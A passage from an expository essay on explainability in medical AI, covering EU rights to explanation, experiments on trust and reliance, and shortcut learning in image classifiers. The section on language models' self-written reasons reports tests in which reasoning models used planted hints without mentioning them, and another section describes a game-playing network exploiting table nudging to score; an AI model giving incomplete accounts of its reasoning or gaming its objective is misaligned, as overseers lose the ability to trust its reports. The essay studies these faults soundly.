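Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. Where it permits such decisions, it requires safeguards, generally including human review and a chance to contest the result. For these decisions, Article 15 entitles the people whose data is processed to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble also mentions an explanation of the individual decision, but preambles are not binding.

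Lawyers disagreed for years about what this information had to include. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* quotes one interpretation, that organisations must explain their choices about the model and the data but need not give a causal account. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation more specific to the individual case. In C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the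 competing interests.

A hospital could answer that kind of what-if question by rerunning its software, as the court's expert did above. But most sepsis alerts fall outside these rules because a doctor makes the final decision. In another judgment, C-634/21 from 2023, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. The patient could argue that the same applies to an alert that staff almost always follow, although that case was not about hospitals.

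The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, but Articles 13 and 14 do not require a reason for every output. Article 13 requires makers to ensure that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the system.

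Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving patients a right to reasons. When a decision significantly and adversely affects someone, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But this right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. AI in medical devices normally counts as high-risk under Annex I, which lists product-safety laws, so Article 86 does not cover a system just because it is a medical device.

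Some medical software could fall under both annexes. Annex III covers systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare. It probably doesn't cover the alert on the surgical ward, but it might cover similar software if the maker intended it to help an emergency department decide whom to see first.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its starting date is less clear, but it would be difficult to use before the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

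EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, into national law. Courts will then be able to order manufacturers to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect when a claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A patient could therefore win a case over an opaque model without anyone fully explaining how it works.

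### The sepsis alert under each rule

Applied to the surgical ward, the rules would give the doctor and the patient quite different things.

| Rule | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| US device test | A product under FDA oversight, but no required reason for the alert | No right to an explanation |
| GDPR Article 15 | Nothing directly | A copy of his personal data; the logic involved if the decision counts as solely automated |
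| GDPR Article 22 | Nothing directly | Human review and a chance to contest, if the decision counts as solely automated |
| AI Act Articles 13 and 14, from August 2028 for devices | Information on accuracy and limits; help with interpreting outputs; the ability to override | Nothing directly |
| AI Act Article 86 | Nothing directly | Probably nothing for a ward alert; possibly an explanation if the software triages emergency patients |

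The most useful right for the patient with the mixed-up sample may be the simple right to obtain his personal data, which Article 15 gives him whether or not the decision was automated. The copy should include the lactate result from a test he never had, so he could find the mistake without an explanation of the alert. If the alert had come from an X-ray, a copy of the image would help much less, because neither he nor his doctor could tell from it what the model had responded to.

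## Do explanations help people trust a model only when it is right?

A doctor may feel confident in her hospital's sepsis software and still wait for another blood test before acting on an alert. Trust is her attitude towards the software, reliance is how she acts on its output, and either can change without the other. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by counting how often people go along with a model's output.

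Neither measure shows whether the model deserves the trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) start from a "contract", a specific thing that people expect of a model, such as correct answers for surgical patients. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust in it is warranted if that ability causes the trust. Trust is unwarranted, for example, when a user trusts a model because its screens look good. Good screens and good models often go together, since both cost money, but this user would trust the model just as much if somebody secretly made it worse. Jacovi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring trust, changing how good the model is and measuring trust again.

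A user who trusts a model because they like its screens may happen to be using an excellent one. Their level of trust is then about right, even though their reason for it is bad. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

When people use a model to make decisions, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a user follows 90% of a model's right advice and 90% of its wrong advice. After the developer adds explanations, she follows 95% of each. She relies on the model more, but she is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

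| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| After explanations | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Someone who always follows | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Someone more selective | 76 | 8 | 88 |

Her accuracy still rises from 74 to 77, because the model is right more than half the time and she now copies it more. A study that reported only this gain would make the explanations look useful, although she would have done better by ignoring them and always following the model. To do better than the model, she has to reject more of its wrong advice than its right advice, as the selective user does.

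### How LIME explains one output

Many of the experiments on reliance use LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a post hoc method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs only the ability to run the model, and it works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
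2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, for example by greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model to the outputs and show the parts with the largest coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

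where f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts remain. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues simply cap the number of parts that g may use.

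Take an invented photo with only two patches, a dog and some snow. The model gives the full photo a 90% chance of showing a wolf. With the dog greyed out the figure is 85%, with the snow greyed out 15%, and with both greyed out 10%. The linear model

g = 0.10 + 0.05 × dog + 0.75 × snow

fits all four outputs exactly, so LIME would highlight the snow. A real photo has many more patches and the fit is only approximate, which is why the weights matter: they make g most accurate near the photo in question.

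Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any input. It recovered more than 90% of the features these models used. A deep network is harder to approximate, and LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour at all. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that the overall colour is responsible.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

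Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether explanations help people spot a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier output "wolf" when the bottom of the photo showed snow or a light background, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's outputs but no explanations. The classifier labeled eight photos correctly, but it labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions again.

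| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights helped the students find the cue. The drop in trust is harder to interpret, because the experiment had no good model for comparison. Students who had become suspicious of every model would have given the same answers. The experiment also had no group that looked at the photos a second time without highlights, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look.

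Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted internet posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was trained on the full posts, including header words such as "Posting", and scored 94.0% on held-back posts but 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words from the second classifier's training data, and it scored 88.6% on the held-back posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers without machine-learning expertise compared explanations of the two side by side and were good at choosing the second, which did better on the web pages, even though the scores on held-back posts favored the first.

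So explanations can help people decide which model to use, at least when a model has an obvious flaw, such as relying on snow or a header word. But the doctor with the sepsis alert is using a model her hospital has already chosen, and she has to decide whether this particular alert is wrong.

### When people can read the whole formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied this second problem in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some could read its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but the researchers chose almost all the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded price. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from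 how they presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who could read the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. But they did not rely on it more, since their own estimates were no closer to its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they would have made better estimates by copying the model.

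The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't, although one would expect seeing it to help them notice the error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

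The third experiment asked people for their own estimates of all the apartments before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then calculate the "weight of advice", a direct measure of reliance:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the readable two-fact model and the eight-fact black box. This time, people who could read the formula corrected the model's predictions for the odd apartments as well as everyone else did.

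The researchers suspected that the formula had given people too much to look at, and that they had therefore overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. Earlier participants had also written down what they thought the model would predict, which may have shifted their own estimates towards that number. The fourth experiment dropped this step, and seeing the formula still made people worse at correcting the errors. This effect disappeared when they saw a message in red pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

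Yet the researchers had found the weakness by reading the formula. They saw how much it added per bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit it. The formula helped them find a fault in the model, but it distracted participants who were pricing apartments. The participants were laypeople recruited online, so we don't know whether it would also distract experts. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user has something to lose, and these participants had very little to lose because they were paid a flat fee whatever they answered.

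### Explanations and team accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, did pay for correct answers. They had noticed that the accuracy gains earlier studies credited to explanations could have come just from people copying the model more, as in the example of the 100 questions. In one of those studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

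They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Those judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right. They couldn't reach that score by always following the model, which was right 84% of the time.

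On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82%. When they saw the model's answer and its confidence, an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, they averaged 89%, better than either people or the model alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

Bansal and colleagues then separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Explanations of its chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better even when the model was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes themselves, and Bansal and colleagues think these people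 may have learned to rely on the model less.

The team also tried explanations designed to discourage blind agreement. When the model's confidence was low, the screen highlighted evidence for the other answer too. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have known to doubt the model without knowing the right answer. Having a person write these explanations didn't raise accuracy either, but on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

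These results make a confidence score the obvious baseline for explanations. It takes a second to read, and it showed people directly which outputs to doubt. But the score has to be reliable, and the network's raw scores were not, so Bansal and colleagues had to adjust them using separate data. A model that has learned a shortcut can also be wrong with high confidence, and then the score gives no warning.

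### What happened when doctors used a biased model

Doctors can check an explanation against their medical knowledge. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps. In their randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. According to PSNet's summary (2024), the clinicians worked at hospitals in 13 American states and saw six AI predictions, either with or without explanations. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were pictures showing what the model had responded to.

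Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without any AI. This is the combined effect of both, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. With the biased model, accuracy was 11.3% lower than without AI, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

The explanations revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes pictures that highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Like the students who saw the snow, the clinicians were shown the clue, but it didn't help them.

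Several differences between the experiments might explain this. The students knew machine learning, saw ten photos together and had to say how the classifier worked, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. Recognising snow in a highlighted patch is also easier than working out that a highlight over bone means bone density. Orgad and colleagues argue that radiologists need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. Jabbour and colleagues tested pictures, and an explanation that said "low bone density" in words might have worked better.

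Other studies of doctors have mixed results, and many are weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it may have come from practice, because the surgeons went through the conditions in sequence.

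According to the review, another of the eight studies is the most rigorous. Its 118 participants saw explanations from LIME, explanations from another attribution method, or altered images showing what would have changed the output. The altered images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and all three measures concern how people felt about the explanations, not whether they became better at rejecting wrong outputs.

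Some evidence suggests that explanations help. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinical users tried to identify genetic syndromes from photos of faces, before and after seeing a model's prediction. When the prediction was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 on average if they also saw an explanation and by 0.056 if they didn't. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without. On average, then, explanations pushed confidence further in the correct direction in both cases. However, these averages are very uncertain, and the researchers call for a larger study to confirm them. Accuracy also followed similar trends with and without explanations.

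*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct. A participant who always agreed with it would have scored perfectly, so the result cannot show that explanations help people reject bad advice. The researchers list this as a limitation.

Overall, the experiments give little support to the idea that showing explanations is enough to make people rely on a model only when it is right, but they don't show that explanations can never work. Most of them tested highlights or formulas shown next to the prediction. Two simple changes to this set-up, asking people for their own judgement first and warning them about unusual cases, did help in the apartment task. Nobody has shown that these changes would also have helped the clinicians.

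### Is it enough to run the model?

Shen concludes more generally that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model, while being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient. Shen starts from contracts like those of Jacovi and colleagues, and takes trusting a model to mean expecting certain behaviour from it on certain inputs. Anyone who can run the model on any input can check that behaviour without knowing what happens inside.

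This argument is logically sound, but the tester has to know which inputs to try, as with the scanner mark. Trying every input is rarely possible, since a model with only 46 yes-or-no inputs can receive about 70 trillion combinations. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort in practice and that interpretation can reduce the amount of data needed. Interpretation may therefore be the only practical way to find a particular fault, even if it is unnecessary in principle.

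Shen also accepts that knowing the rule can be enough, without running the model, when both the model and the contract are simple. A radiologist who reads "if marked, then diseased" knows what the model will output for every image. Knowing the rule stops being enough as models grow. Programmers test large programs even when they can read all the code, and Shen expects the same to hold for large networks.

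The apartment experiments fit the claim that interpretability is not sufficient, since people had the complete formula and still missed the error. They don't prove it, because Shen asks what evidence could justify trust, while the experiments measured what busy people did with the evidence they had. Letting people run the model at will might not lead to better reliance either. None of the experiments described here tested that, because participants saw only cases the researchers had picked.

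A doctor on a ward usually can't test the software on patients of her choosing, so she depends on tests that other people ran. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on such tests extrinsic, because it comes from the model's behaviour and not its reasoning. This trust is warranted only if the tests resembled the cases she sees. A description of the patients in the validation study may therefore be more useful to her than a saliency map, which shows what the model responded to. Unlike the map, the description can show her that her patient belongs to a group the study left out, which is a reason to doubt the model's alert.

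### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

A language model can generate reasons for its own answer. If a doctor asks why its output indicates possible sepsis, it may generate a fluent paragraph about heart rate and lactate. That paragraph is more output from the same model, even if it reads like an expert's justification. LIME at least calculates its coefficients from how the model responds to altered inputs, whereas nothing comparable ties the paragraph to whatever produced the answer.

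An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. Some models write their reasoning before they answer. That text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer, but it can still leave out something that influenced the answer more.

Researchers can test for such omissions by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the remark probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the remark. Suppose the answer changes on 40 of 100 questions and the explanation mentions the professor on 12 of them. The other 28 explanations left out what probably decided the answer. Some answers change by chance between runs, so researchers also have to repeat the question without the hint.

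Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran tests of this kind in 2025 and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. Gu and colleagues removed the pictures from medical questions and also reported convincing but flawed reasoning from the models they tested. The hint tests show that a reader can't assume a model's stated reasons are complete. Because planted hints are artificial, the tests don't measure how often explanations omit something in ordinary use.

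Well-written reasons may also make wrong answers more persuasive. For the LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues used short arguments written by a person instead of highlights, including arguments for wrong answers. These arguments made participants less accurate when the model was wrong. Readers could not tell from an argument's style that it defended a mistake.

A stated reason gives a tester something specific to check. If a language model flags possible sepsis and cites a high lactate result as the reason, the tester can replace that result with a normal one and run the model again. If the model no longer flags sepsis, lactate did affect the answer. If the answer stays the same, lactate may have been irrelevant, or the patient's other results may have been enough without it. Changing those as well, one at a time and then together, would help to tell which.

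## How does interpretation expose errors that a model makes systematically?

A random mistake fits no pattern that anyone can describe. If the lung model's errors in the scanner example have nothing in common, a doctor can't predict which patient the next one will affect. The mark model's errors are systematic because it will repeat them on every image where the mark points to the wrong diagnosis.

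Models make such errors when they learn shortcuts, and nothing in standard training prevents this, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Suppose the disease is hard to see, so that a model gets 80% of the test images right using only the lungs, but 90% using only the mark. Training favours whatever agrees with more of the labels, so the model learns the mark. At the hospital whose scanners mark every image, it gets 50% right, while a model that uses the lungs gets 80%. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment with unequal pneumonia rates.

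Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) argues that the variety of names, including "artifacts", "bias" and "hidden stratification", makes related research hard to find.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos that researchers had used for years. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patterns of edges in different parts of a photo and gives the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep network that had already trained on a much larger image collection. On horses they were almost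 equal, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. (Average precision is 100% when a model ranks every horse photo above all the others.)

To find out what each classifier relied on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This attribution method starts with the model's output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. The rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

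where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. Each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to these contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

In an invented model with two units between the pixels and the output, the score for "horse" is 10, with 8 points from the first unit and 2 from the second. The first unit received 6 from a corner of the photo and 2 from the animal, so its 8 points are divided the same way. The second received 1 from the corner and 3 from the animal, so its 2 points split into 0.5 and 1.5. In total, the corner gets 6.5 points and the animal 3.5. In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used variants of the rule that keep the division stable or treat positive and negative contributions differently, so a map depends partly on the variant.

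The maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the deep network, but some of the maps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the source of the photo. About a fifth of the horse photos had this text because they came from the same horse-themed website. According to the team, nobody had noticed this in almost a decade.

A highlighted corner only suggests that the classifier relies on the tag, so the team tested this by editing photos. When they removed the tag from a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The team also compared horse photos with and without the tag across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably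 larger share of the tagged photos, while the deep network recognised about the same share of both.

The classifier had similar problems with boats, which it recognised by the water beneath them. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training set and partly to the method, which keeps a separate summary for each part of the photo and so makes it easy to exploit a cue that always appears in the same place.

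### Sorting thousands of maps

Nobody can study a map for every photo in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each:

1. Calculate an LRP map for every photo of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
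4. Calculate how many groups the links form.
5. Show a person examples from each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W, where an entry of W is 1 if two maps are linked and 0 if they aren't, and D lists how many links each map has. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues of L (numbers that characterise it) are zero. With a few stray links, three of the four are only close to zero, but a jump in size after the fourth still suggests four groups. The team used a rescaled version of L.

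The method found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One showed a horse and rider, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one in upright photos and the other in wide ones. Sorting the photos themselves grouped them by colour and layout, so it did not separate the tagged ones. A tag covers very few pixels, but it dominates the map of a classifier that relies on it.

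The team already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps, so finding it again was a check on the method. The method also found a new error in the deep network, which had seemed the more reliable model. That network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended rectangular photos by copying the pixels at the edges. This added plain blue strips to the top and bottom of photos of aeroplanes in flight, and the network had learned to treat such strips as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this error when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes.

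The researchers tested this effect by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less and in some photos raised it. On photos without aeroplanes, plain strips also raised the aeroplane score relative to the other fillings, mainly when they were at the top and bottom. The network still recognised aeroplanes mostly by their shape, so this shortcut was weaker than the horse tag. But it came from the researchers' own data preparation, so a test set prepared in the same way would not have revealed it.

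LRP also exposed a strategy that a network had learned from playing Atari's *Video Pinball* rather than from a dataset. The network scored better than people, yet its maps did not highlight the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. Such nudging would make a real machine shut down the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that someone could work this out by watching the network play, but argue that doing so would take many more games.

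### COVID-19 networks that recognised the dataset

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a flaw in the training data. Because X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, developers had taken all of these from one source and all the X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore separated the two groups perfectly. A network can then learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease, as Janizek explains in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

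The team rebuilt such a dataset with 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 images from the NIH, which had also supplied images to Zech and colleagues. They made a second dataset that seemed cleaner because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals and 96,270 other images from one hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

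DeGrave and colleagues tested networks trained on each of two datasets. On held-back images from their own dataset, the networks had an average AUC of 0.992 for the first dataset and 0.995 for the second. On images from the dataset they hadn't trained on, these averages fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Collecting both groups from one region had not solved the problem.

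The team tested two other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models might have been less prone to shortcuts, but their scores also fell. The labels might also have meant different things, because images chosen for a scientific paper probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone with a positive laboratory test. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained.

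Saliency maps then suggested what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to tell left from right, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which sat higher in the COVID-19 images, so the researchers moved the shoulders up in another image without COVID-19. The table gives the reported log odds and the corresponding probabilities.

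| Image and change | Log odds, before and after | Probability of COVID-19, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19, given the other image's letters | 10.00, then 4.37 | 99.995%, then 98.8% |
| Without COVID-19, given the other image's letters | −13.86, then −0.01 | About 1 in a million, then 49.8% |
| Without COVID-19, shoulders moved up | −11.24, then −4.77 | About 1 in 76,000, then 0.8% |

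For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the letters. Judging by their significance values, no random patch lowered the first image's score as much as the letters did, and only four raised the second image's score more than the letters did. So the networks responded to the letters. But even with the wrong letters, the network rated the first image as almost certain to show COVID-19, so it also used other cues. The test can't show whether those were signs of disease or more shortcuts.

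The remaining scores of 0.76 and 0.70 don't settle this either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that detects sex will do better than guessing at both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they measured only the part that disappeared at other hospitals, so how much of the rest was genuine is their judgement.

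Janizek told the Allen School that a network can seem to behave well on a few X-rays, with its problems becoming clear only over many. According to the article, several hospitals had deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Generated images and physicians' descriptions

A saliency map shows where a cue is but often not what it is. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained it to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look like it came from the COVID-19 source, and the reverse. Comparing an X-ray before and after this change shows what distinguishes the two groups.

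The GAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the letters and the edges of the picture. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite group, so the changes included cues the classifiers used. Because the GAN altered the lungs and the letters together, this result doesn't show which of them mattered, and swapping only the letters was a better test.

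Su-In Lee's laboratory, which ran the COVID-19 study, later worked with dermatologists to audit programs that detect skin cancer. In the audit, published in 2023, the researchers generated pairs of images that a classifier rated as more and less likely to show melanoma, and the dermatologists described the differences. Some differences were medically sensible, such as the pattern of pigment in the mole, but others weren't, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photo. With a highlighted patch, viewers would have had to guess which feature mattered, which was a weakness of the pictures that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians. The audit still takes expert time, and it can reveal only changes that the image generator can produce.

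### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many models now learn first from unlabelled data, and they could learn shortcuts even without labels to predict. One common method trains a network to give similar descriptions to similar images, and developers then build classifiers on those descriptions. The network has to learn what counts as similar, and it could learn to treat two X-rays as alike because both have the same scanner mark. Any classifier built on it would then start from descriptions that emphasise the mark over the lungs.

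*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses LRP-based methods to look for this and reports that such effects are widespread. It warns that many later applications can be built on one faulty model of this kind. Their developers may never have seen the model's training data, so they are unlikely to guess the shortcut.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found the effect in models that learn what normal examples look like and flag whatever differs. The paper measured how closely the highlighted pixels matched real defects that people had outlined in the images. Every model studied sometimes flagged an image because of the wrong pixels, each in its own way. Counting only how many faulty parts a model caught would not have revealed this.

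### Do the methods find faults that nobody suspected?

The horse tag and the blue strips surprised the researchers who found them. In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a fault because of how developers had collected the data, and the drop in performance on outside images supported that suspicion before they drew any maps. Interpretation then helped them identify the cues. All three examples are published successes. Researchers who look at maps and miss a shortcut are unlikely to report it, because they don't know they missed it.

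Planting faults avoids this problem, because the researchers know what there is to find. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks on pictures in which the background predicted the animal, and others on data that included wrongly labelled examples. Attribution maps could reveal the reliance on the background, but they didn't reliably identify the wrongly labelled examples. When the team asked people to judge the models, they relied mainly on whether the predictions were right and made little use of the maps. By contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues' students, who spotted the snow behind the wolves, had been asked how the classifier worked.

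In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues made the test more like a real investigation by assuming that the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They planted cues such as a visible tag or a slight blur in medical images and other photos, and checked that the trained models relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, which highlight pixels; scores for named concepts; and lists of influential training examples. None was effective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, and the blur was especially hard to detect. Attribution maps also wrongly highlighted a planted cue in models that did not depend on it.

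The blur is a realistic problem. It affects the whole image, so a map has no single place to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes another way to find such cues, which is to train a small classifier, called a detective, to respond to only one named cue, such as sharpness. If the detective can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

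A detective examines the data rather than the model, so it can reveal a problem before developers train anything, but it detects only the cue it was built for. DeGrave and colleagues took the COVID-19 images for their Spanish dataset from BIMCV, one of the three datasets that passed. They combined these with another hospital's images, and the networks they trained still learned shortcuts. A clean result for sharpness and contrast does not rule out shortcuts that come from lettering or from merging two collections. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that gathering more images of the same sort may not help either.

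These results suggest that attribution can find an unsuspected fault when the cue is visible, stays in one place and recurs in many images, as the horse tag did. If a cue has no location, researchers usually have to suspect it before they can find it. A false alarm does little harm if the researcher then edits the image and runs the model again, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues confirmed their main findings. A map that shows nothing wrong gives much less assurance, because researchers can't run a similar experiment to test for a cue that nobody has named.

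### Grouping failures without looking inside

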